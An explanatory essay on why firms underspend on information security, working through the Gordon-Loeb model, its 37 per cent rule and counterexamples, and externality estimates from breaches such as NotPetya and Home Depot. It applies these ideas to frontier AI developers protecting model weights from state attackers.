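# Why firms underspend on information security, and what this means for frontier AI developers facing state attackers

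## Security spending as an economic decision

Information security means keeping computers and data working and out of the wrong hands. It includes specialist staff, software, locked server rooms, and slower, more careful ways of working. All of these take money or time that a firm could use for something else, so how much security to buy is an economic question as well as a technical one. Since about 2001, researchers in a small field called the economics of information security have argued that many firms buy too little because people outside the firm bear part of the cost of a breach. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are a hard new case because their most valuable asset is a file that foreign governments may want to copy.

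### Expected loss

The basic tool is expected loss, the cost of a bad event multiplied by its probability. If a breach of a firm's customer records would cost it $2 million, and the chance of a breach this year is 10 per cent, its expected loss is $200,000. The firm will lose either nothing or $2 million in any one year, but $200,000 is the average over many such years. A manager can compare that figure with the price of a safeguard.

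Say that $30,000 a year of security brings the chance down to 4 per cent. Expected loss falls to $80,000, a saving of $120,000, so the money is well spent. Raising the budget to $100,000 brings the chance down to 2 per cent, but now an extra $70,000 buys a reduction of only $40,000. A firm that counts only its own money stops at $30,000 and accepts that, on average, someone will break in one year in twenty-five. Getting the chance down to half a per cent might take $400,000, which is twice what the firm expects to lose with no protection at all. This is why zero breaches is not the economic goal. The goal is the lowest sum of spending and expected loss, and that sum usually reaches its lowest point while some risk remains. (The Gordon-Loeb model, the field's standard account of the firm's decision, puts the same reasoning in general form.)

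Expected loss is an incomplete guide to spending because it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 million as equal to a certain loss of $2 million. Only the first could ruin the firm, and a cautious firm will pay extra to avoid ruin. Reliable loss figures are also hard to find. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) point out that security companies have reason to exaggerate losses, while victims have reason to hide them. Their example is a security chief at AT&T who told the US Congress in 2009 that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. They call this figure, about 7 per cent of US GDP at the time, implausible.

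### Private loss and external loss

The $2 million in the example is the firm's private loss, the part of a breach's cost that the breached firm bears. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) lists what this loss can include. The firm is billed for some items, such as forensic work and legal fees. A damaged reputation, a higher cost of capital, and the value of trade secrets that a competitor now also holds are much harder to price. A firm may never find out that someone stole its secrets, even though it bears the loss.

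An externality is a side effect of one party's actions on others. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. The external loss from a breach is the part that falls on others and that the firm is not made to pay for. If a court makes the firm compensate its customers, the compensation becomes private loss, so the split between external and private loss depends on the law as well as on the attack. In Moore and Anderson's example, an electricity company whose control systems fail loses some revenue, but its customers lose far more from the long blackout. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extend the idea to breaches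 that endanger a country's whole economy or its defence.

If the breach in the example also costs outsiders $3 million, the externality ratio γ, which is external loss divided by private loss, is 1.5. The calculation then changes as follows.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus the firm's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
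| $30,000 | 4% | $110,000 | $230,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| $400,000 | 0.5% | $410,000 | $425,000 |

The firm does best at $30,000 and society does best at $100,000. Society has no use for the $400,000 budget either.

### Two ways to spend too little

People often confuse two complaints about security budgets, which the table separates. A firm that spends nothing leaves its owners $90,000 a year worse off than if it spent $30,000. A firm that spends $30,000 is spending the right amount for its owners, but still $70,000 less than the amount that minimises the total cost to society. Economists usually mean this second shortfall when they speak of underinvestment. The Council of Economic Advisers calls it "rational underinvestment" because better management would not fix it.

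To show that a firm spends too little for its own good, a critic has to know how much the firm itself would lose in a breach and how far spending lowers the risk, and then identify safeguards that the firm didn't buy but that would have paid for themselves. A breach alone proves very little, because among a thousand firms that each spend the sensible $30,000, about forty will still be breached every year. Even visible neglect may be in the firm's interest. Moore and Anderson describe a model in which a firm faces many possible lines of attack and does not know which is easiest for the attacker. Such a firm may do best to protect little at first, watch where attackers get in, and fix those places. They argue that such uncertainty can explain low spending as powerfully as externalities can.

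To show that a firm spends too little from society's point of view, a critic needs evidence both that outsiders suffer losses the firm does not repay and that more spending would reduce those losses by more than it costs. If the extra $70,000 in the example lowered the chance of a breach only from 4 to 3.5 per cent, it would save everyone together $25,000, and the firm's decision not to spend it would be right for society too, despite the $3 million of external loss. The second requirement is easy to forget when the external loss is enormous, and it matters most when more spending may not stop the attacker.

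The remedies also differ. Better information can help a firm that misjudges its own interest, but a firm that has judged correctly and does not pay for the harm to others will change course only if its costs change, for example through legal liability, regulation or a subsidy. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies behind those schemes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They may well have been right about all seven industries, but their belief is not itself evidence that the same is true of another industry.

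### How the field began

The argument about incentives entered computer science largely through Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical weakness. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became an epidemic. Who bears the loss affects what a firm buys as well as how much it spends. American banks spent less on security than European ones and still suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

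Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that about 17 people heard the paper at the conference in December 2001, though an earlier version had drawn a larger audience that October. He traces the ideas to a dinner with Varian in May 2000 and credits earlier work, including a 1991 report by the US National Research Council that had already pointed to a market failure in security. Anderson and Varian then organised the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) at Berkeley in June 2002, which Anderson says turned scattered observations into a discipline.

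WEIS still meets every year, and its *Call for Papers* announced the 25th workshop for June 2026, again at Berkeley. The Stanford economist Susan Athey's keynote abstract, in WEIS's *Program* (2026), describes a gap that Anderson would have recognised: few people dispute that a catastrophic cyber failure is a serious danger, yet firms and policymakers do not act accordingly.

### Model weights, their owners and the states that may want them

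Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024) treats them as the asset most worth guarding, because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief also needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, but the design is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may reveal it anyway. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a stolen weight file, which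 a thief can use at once, with stolen know-how, which can improve many later models but only for someone with the computing power and engineers to apply it.

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, builds models at or near the most capable level of the day. These companies differ from the firm with the customer records in two ways. First, they sell online access to their models, so they can't lock the weights away offline. The weights have to be on working systems that engineers and customers use all day. Second, the external loss from a theft may be large. RAND notes that developers have always had a commercial reason to protect their models, but if future models bear on national security, the public's safety will depend on the developers' security as well.

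A state attacker is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for it, that attacks a company's systems or staff. The Council of Economic Advisers describes such attackers as well funded and technically skilled, with aims that may be political, economic or military, and says firms often fail to notice their intrusions. State attackers regularly conduct industrial espionage. In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted members of the Chinese military over breaches at companies including Westinghouse and US Steel, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with cyber espionage. States also have budgets that few criminals could match. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for the US Department of Defense's cyber operations in 2020. Because states don't need to make a profit, they may continue an attack for as long as they want what the company has,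 even after it costs more than it brings in, when a criminal gang would give up.

### The five RAND security levels

Attackers differ so much that calling a system "secure" means little without naming the attacker. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop. The table lists the levels and the resources RAND assigns to each class of attacker, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

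| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
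| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| 5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

State attackers thus appear at two levels, which differ in how much priority the state gives the operation. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. RAND is also more cautious about defences at level 5. It writes that a system at level 4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, while a system at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 could not yet be achieved. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati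 and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level and keeps the cautious "plausibly". In its 2026 policy paper *After Mythos*, IAPS judges most frontier developers currently vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next. The scale does not specify which level a developer should reach. RAND says that letting organisations set their own security goals is reasonable where they answer mainly for their own economic well-being, but a problem where their security matters to society at large. A developer deciding whether to pay for level 4 faces the same choice as the firm with the customer records, but the sums are far larger and far less certain. It may spend too little for the same reasons that ordinary firms do, or it may spend more than they would because of the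 value of what it owns. Which of the causes of underspending that researchers have found in ordinary firms also apply to frontier AI developers?

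## How much a firm should spend: the Gordon-Loeb model

To say that a firm spends too little on security, we need some idea of the right amount. The standard way to work it out comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland. They modelled how much a firm should spend if it cares only about its own losses, and found that, under certain conditions, it should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it expects. Much of the later research concerns those conditions.

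### The firm's decision

The firm in the model has one "information set" to protect, such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website, and makes one decision about it for one period. A breach would cost the firm λ, and the probability that someone attacks is t. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm can't influence t, so they combine t and λ into a single figure, the potential loss L = tλ. If a breach would cost $1 million and the chance of an attack is 40 per cent, L is $400,000. The expected loss with no further spending is vL.

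The words "nothing more" matter because the model concerns additions to whatever security the firm already has. Gordon and Loeb's example of v = 0 is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe but unusable. Information that is already public, such as a listed company's earnings for the last quarter, has v = 1.

The firm now spends an amount z. The breach function S(z, v) gives the probability that an attack still succeeds afterwards. Gordon and Loeb assume three things about it:

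1. S(z, 0) = 0. An information set that nobody can breach stays that way, whatever the firm spends.
2. S(0, v) = v. If the firm spends nothing, nothing changes.
3. More spending always lowers S, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and S approaches zero without ever reaching it. (In the language of calculus, the first derivative of S with respect to z is negative and the second is positive, and both are continuous.)

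Spending z brings the expected loss down from vL to S(z, v)L. The net benefit is that reduction minus its cost:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm wants to make this as large as possible. While another dollar of security cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, the firm should spend it, and it should stop where the cut is exactly one dollar. Writing S_z for the rate at which S changes as z rises, the condition for the optimum is

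−S_z(z, v) · L = 1

The minus sign is there because S_z is negative. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best z is zero. Among firms that should spend something, a larger L always means a larger best z.

### Two breach functions

To get an actual budget out of this condition, one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb offer two families of formulas, which they chose for simplicity and did not derive from data. In class I, spending divides the vulnerability:

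S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Both α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Applying the condition for the optimum gives αβvL/(αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, and solving for z gives

best z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

If v = 0.64, L = $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the expected loss vL is $256,000. Multiplying this by α gives 2.56, and the square root of that is 1.6. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives a budget of $60,000, which is 23.4 per cent of the expected loss. The table compares this budget with others.

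| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 64% | $256,000 | $256,000 |
| $30,000 | 49% | $197,000 | $227,000 |
| $60,000 | 40% | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| $100,000 | 32% | $128,000 | $228,000 |
| $156,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $256,000 |

The first dollar spent on security cuts the expected loss by $2.56 and the sixty-thousandth cuts it by $1, so the best budget is $60,000. With that budget, two attacks in five still succeed. A firm that spent $156,000 would be no better off than one that spent nothing.

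By Gordon and Loeb's own model, the survey they cite at the start of their paper is weak evidence that firms underspend on security. In that 2001 survey, 91 per cent of respondents had detected a breach in the past year, and Gordon and Loeb infer that many firms appear to invest too little.

In class II, spending turns up in the exponent:

S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

The condition for the optimum becomes −αL(ln v) · v^(αz + 1) = 1, where ln is the natural logarithm (ln v is negative, because v is less than 1). Solving for z gives

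best z = ln[1/(−αvL ln v)]/(α ln v)

With the same v, L and α as before, the best budget is now about $29,850, or 11.7 per cent of the expected loss, and 56 per cent of attacks still succeed. The two answers don't contradict each other, because at this vulnerability and at budgets of this size, a given α gives less protection in class II than in class I. Still, the choice of formula halves the budget for a firm with the same vulnerability and potential loss.

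### Why the most vulnerable assets may not deserve the most money

In class I, a firm should spend the most on the assets that are easiest to break into. The firm in the example should spend nothing on an asset with v below 0.25, $60,000 at v = 0.64, and $100,000 at v = 1. In class II, the best budget first rises with vulnerability and then falls, and it is zero for assets that are nearly safe or extremely vulnerable.

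Security spending reduces vulnerability by raising its exponent, so spending that doubles the exponent takes a vulnerability of 0.5 down to 0.25 but takes 0.99 only to 0.98. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm quietly trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and business contacts know of the plan that watching them all would cost a great deal and might still not keep the secret. They advise managers to sort information into low, middle and high vulnerability and normally to concentrate on the middle.

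Whether that advice is sound depends on how much risk a dollar removes at different levels of vulnerability. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the best budget never falls as vulnerability rises if a dollar removes at least as many percentage points of risk from a more vulnerable asset as from a less vulnerable one. Class I meets this condition and class II doesn't.

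In class II, if v is exactly 1, S stays at 1 however much the firm spends. Willemson (2010), in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that no real threat works like that. The main evidence for class II comes from Tanaka and Matsuura, who studied email viruses in Japan and found that class II fitted better than class I. Willemson replies that they compared only those two classes, and that some other formula might fit much better than either.

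The result also changes if security spending deters attackers. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes a version of the model by Kanta Matsuura in which spending lowers both the probability of an attack and the probability that an attack succeeds. If the effect on the attack probability is strong enough, the most vulnerable assets deserve heavy spending. If it is weak, the firm should prioritize moderately vulnerable assets, as in class II, and if spending barely lowers either probability, the firm should spend nothing. So Gordon and Loeb have shown that high vulnerability alone doesn't justify a large budget, but they haven't shown that protecting highly vulnerable assets is usually a poor use of money.

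### The 37 per cent rule

The model's best-known result is that, in both classes, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL, whatever the values of v, L, α and β. Here e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. In class I, the ratio of the best budget to the expected loss is low when spending hardly works, because little of it is worthwhile, and also when spending works extremely well, because a little is enough. The ratio peaks between these extremes at (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 per cent for β = 1, about 30 per cent for β = 2 and about 35 per cent for β = 10, and approaches 1/e as β grows without limit. In class II, the ratio is (ln x)/x, where x = −αvL ln v, and it peaks at 1/e when x = e.

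The rule sets a ceiling, and the best budget is often well below it. In the worked example, the ceiling is about $94,000 and the best budget is $60,000. The ceiling is a share of the expected loss, which already includes the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. If L is $400,000 because a breach would cost $1 million and the chance of an attack is 40 per cent, the ceiling is only 9.4 per cent of what a breach would cost. Gordon and Loeb remark that security vendors and consultants naturally focus on huge potential losses, and that the expected loss is typically about a tenth as large.

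The 37 per cent ceiling applies only to additional spending by a firm that already has some security, and it assumes no fixed costs. If the firm must pay a fixed sum F before further spending has any effect, the best total as a share of the expected loss vL rises by F/vL and can exceed 37 per cent. If F is large enough, the firm should buy no additional security.

### Counterexamples

Gordon and Loeb proved the rule for their two classes and left open whether it holds for every breach function that meets their three assumptions. It doesn't. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, starts from the idea that a firm can sometimes remove a threat completely, at a price b:

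S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and S = 0 from b upwards

Here the ratio of optimal spending to expected loss can reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1), which is just under 50 per cent for k just above 2. In the worked example, with k = 2 and b = $256,000, the firm should spend $128,000.

This function reaches zero, which the third assumption forbids. Willemson therefore replaces the curve, from some point beyond the firm's best budget, with a tail that keeps falling but never reaches zero. Because the tail starts beyond the best budget, it doesn't change that budget, and the counterexample satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. The only reason k has to exceed 2 is to keep the second derivative of S continuous, and Willemson sees no economic reason to require that. Without the requirement, k can come close to 1 and the ratio close to 100 per cent; at k = 1.1 the ratio is 79 per cent.

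As k approaches 1, the curve becomes almost a straight line, so each dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left. A firm that expects to lose $256,000 and can eliminate the risk for $250,000 should spend the money, even though it is 98 per cent of the expected loss.

Kjell Hausken had shown before Willemson that optimal spending can exceed the 37 per cent ceiling, but he used functions that depart further from the original model. One is a logistic curve, on which the first dollars spent reduce the probability of a breach only slightly and most of the reduction comes from the middle of the spending range.

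### Log-convexity

The 1/e ceiling still holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that the logarithm of S is a convex function of spending. Baryshnikov (2012) proved this in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge proved it independently. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, write the condition as S · S_zz ≥ (S_z)², where S_z and S_zz are the first and second derivatives of S with respect to z.

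This condition means that each further dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller one. It is stricter than Gordon and Loeb's third assumption, which concerns the absolute amount of risk that a dollar removes. The table illustrates the difference using Willemson's function with k = 2 and b = $256,000. The firm in the worked example spends $256,000 in four equal steps, and the table gives the share of the remaining risk that each step removes.

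| Step | Class I | Class II | Willemson's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $64,000 | 39% | 25% | 44% |
| Second $64,000 | 28% | 25% | 56% |
| Third $64,000 | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| Fourth $64,000 | 18% | 25% | 100% |

Each equal increase in spending removes some share of the remaining risk. That share falls in class I and stays constant in class II, so both are log-convex. In Willemson's function the share rises, because the remaining risk shrinks faster than the amount removed at each step. The amount removed still shrinks, as the third assumption requires.

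Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. At that point one more dollar removes one dollar of R, which is a fraction 1/R of it. If S is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of what was left at the time. Over z dollars these cuts compound, so the original expected loss vL must have been at least R · e^(z/R). It follows that

z/(vL) ≤ (z/R) · e^(−z/R)

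and the right-hand side can't exceed 1/e, whatever the value of z/R.

Lelarge also describes a situation in which log-convexity arises naturally. A firm chooses from a list of safeguards, and each one multiplies the remaining risk by its own fixed factor, whatever else the firm has bought. A sensible firm buys the best value first, so each later purchase removes a smaller share of the remaining risk per dollar. (To smooth out the steps, Lelarge lets the firm buy a fraction of a safeguard.)

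The condition fails when safeguards depend on one another. Suppose customer records sit behind three entrances and the attacker will try all of them. Closing two may achieve very little, and closing the third may then remove a much larger share of the risk. This pattern is more likely when the attacker is patient enough to try every entrance, which is a reason to be wary of the 37 per cent rule when the attacker is a state.

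Gordon and Loeb have since acknowledged, in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016, with Zhou), that the rule does not always hold when a breach function violates Lelarge's assumptions. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) write in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* that Baryshnikov showed log-convexity to be necessary for the rule. But it can't be necessary in every case, because a function whose best budgets stay near 25 per cent can depart slightly from log-convexity without pushing those budgets above 37 per cent. Which functions describe real security is a more important question. Krutilla and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Farrow and Szanton, who concluded that only data can settle this and that many plausible functions would put the ceiling above 37 per cent.

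### Later versions of the model

The original model covers a single period, as if the firm used up all its security within the year and had to buy it again. Krutilla and colleagues treat security as a stock of equipment, software and skills that lasts for years but gradually loses value. The firm adds to this stock until one more dollar of it reduces the expected annual loss by r + δ dollars, where r is the return the firm requires on its money and δ is the fraction of the stock's value lost each year. The original model is the special case r + δ = 1.

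The change is large even with modest figures. The expected loss in the worked example is $256,000 a year. If δ is 20 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the firm should build up a stock worth $220,000 and spend $44,000 a year maintaining it. Only 20 per cent of attacks then succeed, half as many as in the one-period version, and the yearly upkeep is less than the $60,000 spent there. Building the stock costs 86 per cent of one year's expected loss, even though the breach function is the same class I function for which the 37 per cent rule holds. A manager who capped spending on a lasting project at 37 per cent of a single year's expected loss would therefore reject security that was well worth buying.

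Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new flaw in widely used software. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, built a model in which each attack makes another more likely for a while, defences age, and the firm can adjust its spending at any moment. Their main case is an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 per successful attack. The best spending plan reduces its expected loss over the year from about $395,000 to $142,000. The plan's net benefit is 2.6 to 15 per cent higher than that of the best constant rate of spending, with the largest gains for organisations that start with little protection.

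Reacting to bursts accounts for very little of that gain. Callegaro and colleagues also tried plans that vary over the year but ignore the bursts. For an organisation with no added protection at the start, the best plan beat one based on the correct average number of attacks by only 0.04 to 0.6 per cent. When the simpler plan assumed 27 attacks a year instead of about 60, the gap was 7.6 to 11.4 per cent. In this model, knowing roughly how many attacks to expect is far more valuable than responding quickly to each one. Callegaro and colleagues found no reliable estimates of how often attackers target a single organisation, so the percentages depend on parameters they had to assume.

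Kanai and Matsuura add that spending on security can also win a firm business. In December 2025 the Japanese government announced a system that will rate companies' security from three to five stars, so that customers can check a supplier before they sign a contract. Three stars require a self-declaration that security experts confirm, and four require certification by an outside body. In their model, a rating brings a firm business as well as protection, and publishing it may lead attackers to choose another target. Firms join the scheme to avoid losing customers who insist on a rating, and move up to four stars to win new ones. Once security brings in sales, a ceiling based on avoided losses no longer limits what a firm should spend. The simulations also suggest that if subsidies for three stars are too generous, firms may stay at that level because four stars become less attractive by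 comparison.

### What the model leaves out

L includes only the firm's private loss, so the z that is best for the firm may be too little for society. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added external losses to the model in 2015. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only expected loss and pays nothing extra to avoid ruin. They consider this reasonable for most security decisions but not for catastrophic losses, and they say that the model does not cover the protection of national assets. If the theft of an AI model could ruin its developer or endanger a country, the original Gordon-Loeb model and its 37 per cent ceiling were not meant for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

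The model assumes that the probability of an attack is fixed and that the attacker does not study the firm's new defences to find a way around them. Even in the model by Callegaro and colleagues, bursts of attacks arrive at the same rate however strong the firm's defences are. Ebel and Mitra find that a firm facing an attacker who responds to its defences should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's formulas recommend.

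The model's inputs are also hard to estimate. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for determining the probability of an attack or the vulnerability, and that potential losses are hard to estimate too, especially huge ones. The breach function is harder still, since the firm would have to know how often attacks would succeed at budgets it has never tried. Callegaro and colleagues chose values for their breach function in line with an earlier calibration that used synthetic data. Small errors in these values can change the best budget a lot. If α in the worked example is 0.000005 instead of 0.00001, the best budget falls from $60,000 to about $26,000, and if α is 0.0000039, the firm should spend nothing. A critic who wants the firm to spend $60,000 and a manager who has budgeted $26,000 may therefore disagree only because they assume different values of α, which neither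 has measured.

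## Losses that fall on others

The original Gordon-Loeb model counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses of outsiders. They found a gap between the security budget that is best for the firm and the one that is best for society. The size of that gap depends heavily on how much of a breach's cost falls on others, which economists have found much harder to measure than to model.

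### Adding external loss to the model

The 2015 paper, which the University of Maryland reprinted in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), changes one quantity. The firm's potential loss L becomes (1 + γ)L, where γ is the externality ratio. The breach function S stays the same. Society's net benefit from spending z is then

[v − S(z, v)](1 + γ)L − z

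and it is largest where

−S_z(z, v) · (1 + γ)L = 1

At the budget that is best for the firm, the last dollar spent on security reduces the firm's expected loss by one dollar and other people's by γ dollars. Another dollar would reduce total expected losses by almost 1 + γ dollars, so society would be better off if the firm spent more. This holds for any breach function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, as long as the firm's best budget is above zero.

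Gordon, Loeb and colleagues apply this to the class I firm in the previous section's worked example. Society's best budget is

best z = [√(αvL(1 + γ)) − 1]/α

The firm spends $60,000 whatever γ is. The table includes the paper's results for γ = 0.2 and γ = 1. The same formulas give the row for γ = 4 and the last column.

| γ | Society's best budget | Shortfall at $60,000 | Ceiling on society's best budget | Cost to society of the shortfall |
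|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $75,271 | 20.3% | $113,000 | $1,458 |
| 1 | $126,274 | 52.5% | $188,000 | $27,452 |
| 4 | $257,771 | 76.7% | $471,000 | $244,458 |

The last column shows how far the total of spending and everyone's expected loss exceeds its minimum. At γ = 0.2 the firm spends a fifth too little, but the excess is less than 1 per cent of the total, because the missing security would have cost almost as much as it saved. A rule that forced the firm to spend the right amount would be a net loss if it cost $2,000 to administer. At γ = 4 the excess is more than a quarter of the total.

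Because the extension only multiplies L, the 37 per cent rule limits society's best budget to at most (1 + γ)/e times the firm's expected loss vL, as long as the breach function is log-convex. This ceiling exceeds the firm's expected loss once γ passes e − 1, or about 1.72. At γ = 4, the best budget itself is $257,771, which is more than the expected loss of $256,000. A firm that spent this much would pay more for security than it expected to lose without it, so managers who answer to shareholders are unlikely to do so voluntarily.

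The ceiling limits the whole budget, not the increase in it. In class II, with the same inputs, the firm's best budget is about $29,850 and society's at γ = 1 is about $185,000. The increase is 61 per cent of the expected external loss, and the firm's shortfall is 84 per cent instead of 52.5 per cent. Society's best budget leaves half as much risk as the firm's, and in class II halving the risk costs about $155,000 here, however low it already is. So even a critic who knew γ exactly would need to know how well security spending reduces risk before naming a budget.

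External losses can also justify extra spending on an asset when the firm's own losses don't. In class I, the firm's best choice is to spend nothing extra on an asset with v = 0.2 and the same L, but at γ = 1 the socially optimal amount is about $26,500.

### What the extension assumes

The model shows the direction of the gap, but somebody has to measure γ. It also assumes that a dollar of security reduces private and external losses in the same proportion, and real safeguards often don't. Good backups help a firm recover quickly from an attack that locks its files, but they do nothing for customers whose records the attackers have copied. A firm with a generous security budget could still spend most of it on reducing the losses it bears itself.

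Lawsuits and fines complicate the measurement further, because they turn external loss into private loss. Suppose that γ is 1 and a court makes the firm repay half of what outsiders lose. The firm's potential loss rises to $600,000, the outsiders' falls to $200,000, and γ falls to one third. Society's best budget is still $126,274, because the total loss hasn't changed, but the firm now spends about $96,000. The shortfall drops from 52.5 to 24 per cent. An estimate of γ that ignores compensation will therefore exaggerate the shortfall.

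Some outsiders may gain from a breach. Farrow, in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, points out that stolen intellectual property can bring new competitors into a market, which hurts the victim but may benefit consumers. Economists of crime disagree about whether to count the thief's own gain. They usually don't, but Farrow notes that the question is especially important for intellectual property and cross-border crime. Leaving out such gains makes γ look larger.

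### Harm to customers and employees

When attackers steal personal data, the people it describes may lose money to fraud and spend hours restoring their credit. Farrow counts that unpaid time as a loss, although it never appears in a company's accounts.

The Council of Economic Advisers found indirect evidence that firms escape much of this cost. It studied news of 290 incidents at 186 firms between 2000 and January 2017. Over the seven days after the news, the firms' shares fell by an average of about 0.8 per cent relative to the market. The average fall was only 0.56 per cent after thefts of personal data, compared with 6.32 per cent after thefts of intellectual property. The Council believes that the theft of personal data is mainly an externality, so it does not lower a firm's share price very much.

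That may be right, but share prices measure only the owners' losses. The fall in price would also be small if most stolen records did little harm to anyone. The comparison is also weak, because it rests on 35 thefts of personal data and only five of intellectual property. And a firm's shares can fall sharply when personal data is its whole business. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost more than 140 million people's records in 2017, and its shares fell 41 per cent relative to the market within seven trading days of the announcement.

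### Harm to other firms

Some of the customers' losses pass to other companies. In 2014 attackers used a supplier's login to enter the payment systems of Home Depot, an American retailer, and stole the details of about 56 million payment cards. The Council puts Home Depot's own losses at roughly $300 million. The Credit Union National Association estimated that replacing cards and refunding fraud cost the card issuers $440 million. Dividing the issuers' losses by Home Depot's gives a γ of about 1.5. This is probably too high, because the association represents lenders who wanted compensation and Home Depot's figure already includes legal costs. In 2017 the company settled with affected lenders for more than $25 million, which moved that much of the loss back to Home Depot.

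The owner of a hijacked machine may lose almost nothing. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords. They used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic. For much of a day in October, people had trouble reaching Twitter, Amazon and Netflix. The Council blames manufacturers who cut costs by leaving out security. Neither the manufacturers nor the devices' owners paid for the disruption, so the ratio γ was enormous, but mostly because the private loss was tiny. The external loss in dollars is a more useful measure here than the ratio.

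The best measurement of harm through supply chains comes from a state attack. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. The software spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the drug company Merck could not supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

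Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly and followed the damage along their supply chains. The eight companies reported costs of about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Crosignani and colleagues call this estimate conservative. They found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers, or on the customers of the affected customers.

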